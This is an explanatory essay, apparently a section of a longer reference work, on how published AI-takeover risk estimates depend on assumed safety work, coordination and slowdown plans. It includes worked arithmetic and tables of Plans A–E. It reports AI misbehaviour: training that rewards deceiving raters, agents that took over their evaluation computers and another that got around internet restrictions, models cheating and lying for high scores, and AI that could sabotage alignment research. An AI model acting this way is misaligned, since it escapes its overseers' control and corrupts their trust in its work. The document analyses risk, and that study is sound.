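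Two published versions of this answer differ in scope. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, reported a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. The summary in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* is narrower, giving a 90% chance that, without additional intervention from "current longtermists", AI would not cause human extinction by working against humans in pursuit of its own goals. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, and many of them worked on or funded AI safety. Shah later said that the narrower wording was the best one available, and that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%.

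The remaining 10% therefore leaves out deliberate misuse and takeovers that people survive. It still assumes plenty of safety work, since it excludes only additional work by longtermists. Shah's main reason for optimism was that AI would improve gradually and AI researchers would fix faults as they appeared. He cited fairness, where a great deal of research followed after people noticed a problem. He also expected companies to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. His estimate therefore belongs near the second level, but it assumes rather more conscientiousness than the law or the market would require.

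He gave less weight to the work people do by default if they had no time to do it. When asked to imagine AI going from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70% or more, though he trusted this number even less than his others. His total estimate was 10%. If both estimates covered the same event, he could have given such a jump at most about a 14% chance, because 70% of 14% is about 10%.

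Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, considered a similar level of effort in 2022 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Her report, *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*, assumed that companies would race to train the most powerful models they could, that present methods would be enough to build them, and that safety work would concentrate on everyday behaviour. Human raters make mistakes, so a model that understood them well could often score higher by telling them what they wanted to hear than by being honest. Training would then reward deception, and the model could behave well until it was strong enough to take control. Her conclusion that takeover was likely depends on all three assumptions, so it was not her overall forecast.

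Shah answered this argument in the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in December 2025. He agreed that developers could easily accidentally train a model to deceive people, and thought this might even be likely. But developers reward models for tasks that last a week or a month at most, so he expected such a model to look for ways to get a high score in that time, a much smaller goal than taking over the world. He admitted that short-term deception might grow into long-term scheming, but thought nobody had shown that this would happen by default.

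The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation, partly supports each side. The agents were trying to do well on a test, as Shah's argument would suggest. But Christiano argues in his lectures that they followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that they mainly lacked the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles. Shah gave his interview seven months before the incident, so it doesn't include his view of it.

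In 2019 he was estimating the risk without extra help from people like himself. He gave no new percentage in the opening discussion of risk, but he now thinks that ordinary alignment techniques, including those his own team develops, will probably prevent a catastrophe. He is optimistic partly because he expects developers to see the problems that originally worried him early enough to work on them. Those problems concern models too capable for people to oversee, so he does not base his optimism on how well today's models behave.

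### A figure for a described plan

Buck Shlegeris described a specific plan rather than relying on vague words such as "default". In a talk in early 2023, he considered a company that could soon build AI powerful enough to transform the world, and that feared someone less careful would do so if it waited. The company would start with the usual method, training a model on text from the internet and then on people's ratings of its work. It would use other AI systems to help the raters catch answers that might otherwise fool them. It would also give the model fake opportunities to do something catastrophic, to test whether its good behaviour was an act.

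When he published the talk, Shlegeris added that he regretted its relaxed tone. If companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years, he thought there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover, which he called totally unacceptable. That range had come to feel low to him because his estimates had once been much higher and he often argued with more pessimistic people. He hoped that much better evidence of safety and a slower pace at the end could reduce the risk to about 1%.

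Companies could adopt parts of the plan without worrying much about takeover. Shlegeris believed almost everyone would have thought of using AI to check AI even if no alignment researcher had suggested it. But he also thought companies would probably do something riskier than the whole plan, so his overall estimate for AI deployed in that period was probably above 10–20%.

In 2026 he put the risk of takeover within ten years at about 35%. He may now expect companies to do less than he described, or he may have less faith that the plan would solve the technical problem. We would need a new estimate of the risk under the 2023 plan to tell these explanations apart.

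### When the expected effort changes

An estimate that assumes future safety work should change with news about that work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was considerably more pessimistic than the researchers with moderate estimates, lowered his probability of doom from 85% to 70% in 2023. AI's abilities had advanced almost exactly as he had expected, so he had little reason to change his estimate because of them.

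The response had surprised him. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, had said publicly that they were worried. The public and political elites had responded to warnings about AI better than he expected, and leading companies had acknowledged that superintelligence might kill everyone and called for regulation. He also mentioned some progress in alignment and in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He now thought companies were less likely to dismiss the danger and persuade governments to ignore it until it was too late.

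In the same discussion, another commenter said he would expect doom to be more likely than not if people made only small efforts to avoid it. He put the risk at about 20–30% because he expected substantial efforts. This is not far above the 10% risk implied by Shah's 2019 estimate, but the two men would disagree sharply about what would happen without those efforts.

### How the same 20% can describe different problems

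This difference is easier to see with a simple formula. Let D be the risk if nobody made any effort, and let s be the share of it that the expected effort removes. The overall risk is then

R = D × (1 − s).

The table shows three made-up researchers who all publish an estimate of 20%. The last column shows what each estimate should become if safety work removes only half as much of the risk as the researcher expected.

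| View of the problem | Risk with no effort (D) | Share removed (s) | Published risk (R) | Risk if effort removes half that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 25% | 20% | 20% | 22.5% |
| Harder | 50% | 60% | 20% | 35% |
| Very hard | 80% | 75% | 20% | 50% |

Bad news about safety work would barely affect the first researcher's figure, but it would raise the third's by 30 percentage points. The first might reasonably spend money on some other danger. The third thinks the world is relying on a huge effort it has not yet made, and would be alarmed if people took her 20% to mean the problem was under control.

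The formula treats D as known, although researchers are often unsure how hard the problem is. Christiano gave this uncertainty as part of the explanation for his 50%. He had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and he thought someone confident that it was real and hard to fix could reasonably double his probabilities.

Suppose, to simplify, that his 50% meant a 50% chance that takeover was certain without safety work and a 50% chance that it would never happen. All of his 15% would then come from the first case. The risk in that case would be 15 ÷ 50 = 30%, so safety work would succeed 70% of the time. He did not spell out such a model, but it shows how a moderate estimate can combine real doubt about the danger with a fair amount of confidence in the people working on it.

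The benefit of more work also depends on how hard AI safety is in each of these possible worlds. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (August 2019), Gleave, then a doctoral student, gave roughly a 10% chance that AI safety was very hard. A modest increase in research might achieve little in that case, and it would be unnecessary if companies would solve the problem anyway. Extra work would do the most good between these extremes. Gleave thought even a few more people could make a large difference, especially if they got other AI researchers to pay more attention to safety.

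Futures that end badly may also involve less safety work than average. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Christiano guessed that alignment failures made the future 10–20% worse in expectation, after allowing for the chance of no failure. The loss from the worst possible failure would be close to 100%. When he pictured a failure, he usually imagined people not trying very hard to prevent it, understanding less and less of what was going on, and gradually losing control of the world. Someone can therefore expect a serious safety effort and still think that most of the risk comes from futures without one.

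### What the 2026 estimates count on

Christiano has become much more worried since 2023. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as having long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and be made safe. In 2023 he estimated a 15% chance of AI takeover, counting every system that humans would ever build. In September 2026 he gave the same probability for a catastrophic loss of control within three years.

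His estimate for a world that takes little care has not risen with his near-term figure. In 2023 he put it at 50% if no one tried to avoid takeover, and in November 2026 he again spoke of a coin flip, this time if AI were built in the quickest and easiest way. The conditions differ, so this is weak evidence that his view of the underlying problem has stayed the same. But he may have raised his near-term figure mainly because he expects dangerous systems sooner. In Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he put the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, though he said the data behind the estimate deserved little confidence.

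In introducing the lectures, Wiblin described the risk as perhaps as high as 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions". His wording applies that figure to a world where today's safety effort continues. Christiano applied it to a world where companies take the quickest and easiest route, which would mean less effort than today, since companies already test their models and hold some of them back.

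Christiano does not expect any particular line of research to be enough. He told BetaKit in October that RLHF was extremely difficult to scale and would probably break down at some point, and that nobody knew which of the alternatives would work. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical approach in case present methods fail completely. He put that approach's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. Several such efforts could still offer a good chance that at least one succeeds, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason.

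AI may do much of the safety work that these estimates count on. Shah suggested in 2019 that researchers should aim to ensure the safety of systems about ten times as intelligent as people, and then ask those systems to help with the next ones. Shlegeris's 2023 talk included two such jobs for AI, alignment research and the more routine work of checking what other systems produce. Thousands of copies of a model could work at once, so if they did good work, safety effort could grow enormously within a few months without more human researchers.

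That is far from certain, because people would need to trust these systems before they had solved the problem the systems were working on. Christiano says in his lectures that models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A model that treated alignment research as another test might produce wrong results that impressed its supervisors. Christiano also told BetaKit that people would soon find much of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI to review other AI, which brings its own risks.

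How much AI labour helps will therefore depend on how easily people can check the results. A model that finds a security hole can demonstrate it, and a computer can verify a formal proof. It is much harder to confirm that a more powerful system would behave well once it had the chance to take control, since people can't safely give it that chance. Researchers could get a lot of help with tasks like the first two but very little with this one.

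Removing alignment research from training data, the change Shah described, may make a model less likely to evade its developers' safeguards but also less useful as an alignment researcher. A forecaster who counts on both the stronger safeguards and the research help in full is counting some of the same effort twice.

Christiano's estimates already allow for work done by AI. When asked in 2023 how his figures depended on progress in alignment, he said they had little to do with any research then under way and depended more on unknown facts, including how much intellectual work AI would do before it could take over. Someone who expects AI to do years' worth of reliable safety research by then can reasonably give a low figure while thinking that the human effort is far too small. But if AI systems become dangerous before they become trustworthy assistants, most of that work will never happen.

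## How much slowing down by companies and governments do the figures assume?

Most of the safety work assumed in these estimates takes time, and a company in a close race may have little to spare. A company that is ahead can slow down alone and use its lead time, the time before a competitor catches up, for safety work. Companies and governments can also create time through coordination, meaning agreements or rules that slow AI development or hold it to shared safety conditions. An overall risk estimate has to account for coordination too.

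### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt has described his assumptions about slowing down more fully than most researchers have. In a 2025 post, he sorted possible futures by political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, and introduced a plan for each level, labeled A to E.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Lead time | What they do with it |
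|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI improves slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Secure a lead and concentrate on safety while it lasts |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Spend the lead on misalignment, then quickly hand AI development over to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | Shorter than in C | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
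| E | Almost nobody | Hardly any | Try to build political will |

A handover means letting AI systems build and check their own successors, because people can no longer keep up. Greenblatt expected the handover in Plan C to be fast and possibly "janky" (badly put together).

He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. In the 2022 poll, his answers ranged from 28% to 73% depending on the arrival date. The comparison is rough, because the poll asked about a broader event and the five plans differ in safety effort as well as time, but it suggests he thinks the world's response matters more than the arrival date.

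His overall estimate of about 35%, which he gave on Shlegeris and Greenblatt's podcast, limits how likely he can think the two extremes are. Suppose only Plans A and E were possible, and let w be the probability of Plan E. Then

75% × w + 7% × (1 − w) = 35%,

so w = 28 ÷ 68, or about 41%, and Plan A would get the other 59%. Greenblatt must also allow for Plans B, C and D. Since they are riskier than Plan A, any weight he puts on them leaves less room for Plan E, and 41% is the most that Plan E could have. In the same way, Plan A could have at most 59%.

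He almost certainly gives Plan A far less than that. In July 2026 he said a more detailed proposal with the same name "isn't likely to happen". If he gave Plan A a 10% chance, the other four would have to average (35% − 0.7%) ÷ 0.9 = 38%. Ruling out Plan A would then raise his overall estimate by only about three points.

Given those numbers, Greenblatt's 35% relies very little on a long international slowdown. It could depend much more on smaller steps by the US government or a single company, which might keep the world out of Plan E. He also thought people should mainly work on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies have the most influence.

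### Lifland's three ways to succeed

In 2022 Eli Lifland gave humanity about a 50% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI. He divided this 50% by how people would avoid it:

- 10 points for futures where alignment turns out to be fairly easy and common-sense safety work is enough;
- 20 points for futures where hard technical work succeeds without much help from governance, probably with weaker AI systems helping to align stronger ones;
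- 20 points for futures where hard technical work succeeds with very strong help from governance or coordination. Slowing down would give researchers a long time with AI systems that were advanced enough to be useful but not yet able to cause a catastrophe.

If coordination failed in every future covered by the last 20 points, and all of them went badly, Lifland's risk estimate would rise from 50% to 70%. The increase would probably be smaller, because technical work alone might still succeed in some of those futures.

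This effect is much larger than the three points for Greenblatt's Plan A, but Lifland was describing something broader. Strong help from governance could include action by a single government, which Greenblatt would count under Plan B.

Lifland's 20 points also combine two judgements, how likely strong coordination is and how often it would work. He would get 20 points if he thought coordination had a 25% chance of happening and an 80% chance of preventing a catastrophe if it did, or if he thought those chances were 50% and 40%. News that governments were about to sign a strong agreement should lower his estimate of the risk much more if he holds the first view.

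### What developers would do with more time

In a race, every company has a reason to skip tests that its competitors might skip, but an agreement can remove that reason. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* compares a joint US–Chinese slowdown to arms control, because each side could take the time it needs without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

Developers would also need the time because some safety measures are slow or expensive, as Daniel Kokotajlo argued in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). An aligned AI will probably take more resources to build than an unaligned one of the same ability, just as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without them. If the extra resource is computing power, training will take longer. Kokotajlo thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence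 at the maximum possible speed.

Rodriguez asked why companies couldn't fix each problem as it appeared, as OpenAI could after the Hugging Face incident. Kokotajlo replied that tests may not expose an AI that is hiding its aims. Developers might also use several new training methods before reaching superintelligence, with several training runs for each. If they sometimes had to start again, the delays would add up.

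He thought that alignment would take more than a few months, and probably more than a year. Even a decade would probably not be enough if humans did all the research. But he found it plausible that a billion AI researchers of human ability, working at 100 times human speed, could solve the problem in a few years if they were honest and already aligned. Much of a ten-year slowdown would therefore go into developing AI researchers that people could trust.

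A company with a lead of only a few months has to choose when to use it. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, think it should normally keep going until its AI can do both AI research and safety research, and then pause. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises their notes on this choice. Stopping earlier would be safer in the short run, but the AI would be less help during the pause. They also think the company should save part of its lead for after it hands control to AI systems, so that those systems have time to proceed carefully.

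### How a slowdown can fail

The notes assume that the company has a lead of 1 to 12 months and that its leaders will make very large sacrifices to avoid a takeover. When the lead runs out, the company has to go on developing AI or let a less careful competitor overtake it. Even under these assumptions, the notes describe a misaligned takeover as "arguably the most likely outcome", and they say companies will probably act much less reasonably in practice.

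A leading company gives up less by slowing down if its competitors depend on its work. If Chinese companies progressed mostly by copying or stealing American models and algorithms, they would slow down too if the American leader did. According to the notes, an early slowdown would then have basically no downside. If Chinese companies could make the same advances on their own, the American company would use up its lead by slowing down.

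An international agreement could give everyone more time, but it could also collapse. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write AI 2027, pointed out that the START and New START nuclear treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. He also warned that a country might hide some of its AI chips and keep developing AI in secret. As chips and algorithms improved, dangerous AI might eventually need so little hardware that inspectors could no longer find it.

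If an agreement to slow down collapsed, the world could be worse off than before. Kokotajlo noted that countries would probably keep building data centres during a slowdown. If they started racing again, they might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped, and AI would improve much faster.

**Example.** Suppose the risk of takeover is 60% without an agreement, 20% with one that lasts, and 70% with one that collapses. If the agreement has probability p of lasting, it lowers the overall risk when

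20% × p + 70% × (1 − p) < 60%,

which is true for any p above 20%. If a collapse would instead raise the risk to 90%, the agreement would need a better than 43% chance of lasting. So a fairly fragile agreement can be worth having, but only if its failure would not make the race much more dangerous.

Alexander thought the other dangers of a long wait, such as war and engineered pandemics, would justify limiting the slowdown to decades but would not justify racing.

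### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and governments use the extra time well. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction".

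The agreement begins in 2029. The two countries declare where their AI chips are, let each other's inspectors into their data centres and pause all new training. They keep using existing models while they install devices that can detect secret training.

Training starts again in 2030 under four principles. Countries slow down whenever they need to for safety, publish almost all AI research, let other companies and countries catch up, and make progress reversible. To make it reversible, the US and China build new data centres where the other could easily seize or attack them, so both would lose computing power if the agreement broke down. They pause again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and spend several years on alignment before moving on to superintelligence.

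A supplement by Lifland considers what might happen if the US chose differently and compares the options. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the results. The table converts Lifland's estimated chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover into a takeover risk. Takeoff here means the time from an automated coder to AI capable of taking over. The last column gives the range of probabilities that Lifland, Greenblatt and three coauthors assigned to each plan. The plans' letters resemble those in Greenblatt's 2025 post, but the definitions have changed.

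| Plan from 2029 | Takeoff | Takeover risk (Lifland) | Chance of happening (five authors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI programme and use the lead for safety | About 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company uses some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
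| D: race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he was confident that Plan A was much better than B, C or D. On these numbers, a little slowing down could help a lot. Going from Plan D to Plan C adds only about five weeks to the takeoff but cuts the risk by 15 points, while going from Plan C to Plan A adds nearly five years and cuts it by another 32. However, a company that chose Plan C would probably also take safety more seriously in other ways, which would account for some of the 15 points.

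Other authors disagreed with Lifland. Greenblatt put the takeover risk in Plan C at about 20%, while Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at about 70%. For Plan D, the estimates ranged from 45% for Greenblatt to 90% for Kokotajlo. Their estimates for Plan A were much closer, ranging from 19% to 30%. Greenblatt's 2025 estimate for his own Plan A was only 7%, but he assumed about ten years of lead time, while the new estimates cover a range of ways governments might carry out the plan.

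Rodriguez and Cox reported a lower risk under Plan A, for which Kokotajlo cited roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. They also gave the plan a higher chance of happening, 5–20%. Kokotajlo may have had a well-executed version in mind, and he still thought overall that people would not solve the problems in time.

Lifland's estimates imply a fairly high overall risk. Suppose the five plans are the only possibilities. The weights most favourable to slowing down, within the authors' ranges, are 15% for A, 15% for B, 25% for C+, 20% for C and 25% for D. With Lifland's risks, the total is

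0.15 × 28% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.25 × 55% + 0.20 × 60% + 0.25 × 75% = 56%.

That is well above the 35–40% that online lists give for Lifland. The listed figure may be out of date. If it is current and refers to takeover, he must be giving substantial weight to safer futures outside the table, such as an indefinite halt to AI development or an AGI that arrives much later.

### Objections to the plan

Many critics doubted that governments would agree to Plan A. The blog post *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collected their objections, including that the US would never do it and that China would never do it. Kyle Corbitt thought the politics were naive. He could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the US had picked Canada because it would be easy to attack.

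A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned an earlier step. The plan seems to need American leaders to accept by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy has to include China, but the reader thought most politicians saw AI and China as separate issues. If politicians did come to fear superintelligence, the reader added, they might take over the AI companies instead, which would be easier to explain to voters than a long agreement with China.

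Other critics rejected the plan's view of AI. The journalist Timothy Lee doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to start. In a July 2026 commentary quoted by Hamamoto, the economics writer James Pethokoukis objected to the forecast that the US economy might grow by 50% in one year. Someone who shares either view may still think an agreement is possible, but will see less reason for governments to make one.

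Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Plan A doesn't go far enough. He expects that people using AI systems to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead anyway. He would prefer a complete halt, but thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop. The authors have some sympathy for a halt, but expect it would eventually break down and lead to another race.

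These objections affect a risk figure in different ways. A forecaster should give Plan A less weight if governments are unlikely to agree, and should raise the risk under Plan A if Soares is right about alignment. The people who proposed Plan A have already accepted much of the political objection, since they give it a chance of 15% at most.

They have also changed their minds about how it might begin. In August 2026 they suggested that the US might start with domestic regulation and then try to extend it to other countries. Their options included a temporary pause, or a rule that companies may only use AI models at least nine months old to automate AI research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he may regret writing a scenario in which so little happens before the deal with China. He thinks domestic regulation would be easier to pass and would make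 the deal more likely.

### Which plan is the world nearest to?

All five authors who estimated how likely each plan was thought Plan D, the race, was the most likely. Larsen gave it 50%, and the other four gave it between 25% and 30%. Events in 2026 give some reasons to expect more slowing down than these estimates imply, and some to expect less.

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the reasoning behind Plan C, in which a company can slow down only as far as its lead allows. But the old pledge would have mattered most in a close race, so dropping it should move some weight from Plan C to Plan D.

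OpenAI's pauses, by contrast, are evidence that companies sometimes do slow down. After the Hugging Face incident, the company stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After another agent got around restrictions on its internet access in September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) added that the company had called off a release planned for October.

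A leading company will therefore sometimes stop when it is worried enough, which should move some weight from Plan D to Plan C. The shift should be small, because two weeks is less than a quarter of the shortest lead time in Greenblatt's Plan C. OpenAI was also responding to failures it could see. It would be harder to decide to spend months looking for a failure that the AI might be hiding, since managers would have fewer results to justify the delay.

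In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He found this very encouraging because companies had until recently said they would do roughly what Plan D describes. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called for a slower pace. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

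These statements should move a little weight from Plan D to C+, and a very small amount to Plan A because the letter includes a request for international action. Companies that support shared rules are less likely to lobby against them. However, the letter does not make anyone slow down, and evaluators can only report a danger unless someone has agreed to act on their findings.

In the White House accord of 29 September, six technology companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but this accord is also voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump promised in the same week never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The accord might become a basis for later regulation, or politicians might use it as a reason not to regulate. It should hardly change the weights until the auditors have reported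 a serious problem and a company has responded.

On 25 September the US announced an agreement with China to hold talks on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments would have to talk before they could agree on a slowdown, so this should make Plan A somewhat more likely. But Plan A also requires them to count each other's chips and inspect each other's data centres, and neither has agreed to that.

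Kokotajlo recommended a more direct measure to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He cited estimates that the leading companies use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to about 10%. A law requiring such a cut would be strong evidence for C+. The recommendation alone is weak evidence, because he already wanted the US to slow down.

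**Example.** Suppose a forecaster uses Lifland's takeover risks. She moves 3 points of weight from C to D because of Anthropic's new policy, 5 from D to C because of OpenAI's pauses, 5 from D to C+ because of the letter and the promises that followed, and 2 from D to A because of the dialogue. Her overall risk changes by

0.45 − 0.75 − 1.00 − 0.94 = −2.24 percentage points.

The two points that she moved to Plan A lower the risk almost as much as the five she moved to C+. A verified agreement would therefore lower the risk a lot, but early signs of one should change her overall figure only a little. She might also decide that the incidents behind OpenAI's pauses show that AI is harder to control than she thought. If that raised her risk under every plan by three points, her overall figure would go up.

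In early October 2026, the world still looked closest to Plan D. The companies were more willing to stop than at the start of the year, but they were still competing to automate AI research, and no government had required them to slow down.

Few researchers have said how these events changed their estimates. According to the introduction to his Lawfare interview, recorded on 3 August, Kokotajlo had already changed his odds that policymakers would adopt Plan A. His remarks about the letter suggest that he raised them. He made that change before OpenAI's pauses, the White House accord and the dialogue with China, and it was to the chance of a slowdown, not of catastrophe.

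Christiano sounded more worried in November than before the accord and the dialogue, so any reassurance they gave him probably did not outweigh his other reasons for concern.

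## How do the three assumptions affect one another?

Subtracting a fixed number of points from a headline estimate for each changed assumption, such as a later date, more safety work or an agreement to slow down, usually gives the wrong answer. Suppose the risk is 45% if AGI comes early and companies race. A later date alone would lower it to 30%, and strong coordination alone would lower it to 15%. Subtracting both reductions, of 15 and 30 points, would bring the risk to zero. But if a later date removes a third of whatever risk there is, and coordination removes two thirds, the two together leave 45% × 2/3 × 1/3 = 10%.

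The assumptions also affect one another's probabilities. A forecaster who starts to expect AGI sooner may have to expect less safety work and weaker coordination.

### One formula for all three

Let t stand for the date when AGI arrives, e for the safety effort people have made by then, and c for the strength of coordination. The probability of a catastrophe C is

P(C) = Σ P(t) × P(e | t) × P(c | t, e) × P(C | t, e, c)

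where Σ means adding up the results for every combination of date, effort and coordination. In words, the four factors are:

- P(t), the probability that AGI arrives at that date;
- P(e | t), the probability of that much safety effort, given the date. If AGI comes by 2027, Forethought expects the safety community to be fairly rich but unable to spend most of its money well in time;
- P(c | t, e), the probability of that much coordination, given the date and the effort. Researchers might demonstrate a danger that persuades governments to act, or make AI look safe enough that governments see no need to;
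- P(C | t, e, c), the risk of catastrophe once all three are settled.

In 2022, Lifland asked forum readers to estimate the risk of AI catastrophe for each date AI might arrive. Each estimate already averaged over the safety work and coordination that the respondent expected by that date.

Suppose, for example, that a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to come early or late. Each risk below is an average over the safety work she expects on that timeline, so the arithmetic doesn't include safety work separately.

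| | Risk with weak coordination | Risk with strong coordination | Chance of strong coordination | Risk for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | 45% | 15% | 10% | 42% |
| Late AGI | 30% | 10% | 50% | 20% |

The risk for early AGI is 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 15% = 42%, and for late AGI it is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%. Her headline figure is halfway between them, at 31%.

A colleague accepts her four basic risks but thinks coordination is 30% likely whether AGI arrives early or late. His risks are 36% for early AGI and 24% for late AGI, so his headline figure is 30%, and the two seem to agree almost perfectly.

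Then both see evidence that AGI is coming sooner, and raise the chance of early arrival from 50% to 80%. Her estimate rises to 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 20% = 37.6%, and his rises to 0.8 × 36% + 0.2 × 24% = 33.6%. Hers rises by 6.6 points and his by only 3.6, because the evidence also lowers her overall chance of strong coordination, from 30% to 18%.

Lifland's experience of writing AI 2027 gives some support to her view. On the AXRP podcast, he said the team had tried to write a good ending for a world where solving alignment took more than a two- or three-month slowdown. They struggled to make it seem realistic because the geopolitical assumptions they needed were so hard to justify. However, what a few forecasters could imagine is weak evidence about what governments would do. The link with the date may also weaken over longer periods. Forethought thinks China and the US would be about equally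 likely to lead in 2045, which could make both keener either to negotiate or to win.

### Learning that AGI is late and making it late

A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, but pushing the needle back up won't prevent one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that distinguishes observing something from intervening to change it. P(C | late) is the probability of catastrophe given that we see AGI arrive late. P(C | do(late)) is the probability if someone intervenes to make it arrive late. The two differ when something else affects both the date and the risk.

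For example, suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to improve, and AGI has a 90% chance of coming early if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard.

| | Risk if AGI is early | Risk if AGI is late |
|---|---|---|
| AI is easy to improve | 45% | 35% |
| AI is hard to improve | 25% | 15% |

In both rows, a later date lowers the risk by 10 points. But someone who sees AGI arrive late can be 90% sure that AI was hard to improve, so she should put the risk at 0.1 × 35% + 0.9 × 15% = 17%. By the same reasoning, she should put it at 43% if AGI arrives early, which is 26 points higher.

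Forcing a delay would not make AI any harder to improve, so the chances of it being easy or hard would still be even. The risk would then be 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 15% = 25%, compared with 35% if someone forced AGI to come early. The delay itself therefore accounts for only 10 of the 26 points, and the other 16 arise because the date AGI arrives is evidence of how hard AI is to improve.

Someone deciding whether to support a pause needs to know how much it would change the risk. She can't work this out by subtracting one entry from another in a list of risks by arrival date, because each entry gives the risk if AI is observed to arrive on that date, not the risk if AI is deliberately delayed until then. She also needs to know what would cause the delay, because a technical obstacle and an agreement would leave developers and governments in different positions.

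| | Delay caused by a technical obstacle | Delay caused by an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Present methods have fallen short, so developers may build AGI in a way that today's safety research does not cover | Present methods may still work, so progress could be very fast if the agreement ends |
| Competition | Companies keep racing, and those behind have time to catch up | Companies have less reason to cut corners while their rivals comply |
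| Institutions | Governments have not shown that they can act together | Governments have agreed on rules and may have learned to check compliance |

The forecaster who put the risk of catastrophe from late AGI at 20% was averaging over both kinds of delay. She should raise her estimate to 30% if she learns that an obstacle caused the delay and coordination is still weak, or lower it to 10% if she learns that a strong agreement caused it.

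Even 10% might be too low if governments signed the agreement only after an incident showed that AI was harder to control than she had thought.

### Dates that assume no slowdown

A forecaster who factors in an agreement that delays AGI has to adjust her dates as well as her risk estimates. This is easy to overlook when she borrows the dates from someone else. The AI Futures Project, for instance, now assumes in its dates that progress will be as fast as is technically feasible, which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

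One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The group's model produced 70% and nearly 90% with his inputs, but he felt those results were too confident. His own estimates allow for technical delays but not political ones.

A hypothetical forecaster uses Halstead's 60% as her chance that AGI comes early, treating the automated coder as AGI for simplicity. She thinks there is a 20% chance of an agreement that would delay it past 2030, however easy the technology proves to be. She puts the risk at 45% if AGI comes early, 30% if it comes late without an agreement, and 10% if it comes late because of one.

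If she assumes no slowdown anywhere, her figure is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 30% = 39%. That is a sound conditional estimate, as long as she states that assumption.

For an all-things-considered estimate, she has to allow for the agreement in the dates too. The chance of early AGI falls to 0.8 × 60% = 48%. Late AGI without an agreement gets 32% and the agreement gets 20%, so her figure is

0.48 × 45% + 0.32 × 30% + 0.20 × 10% = 33.2%.

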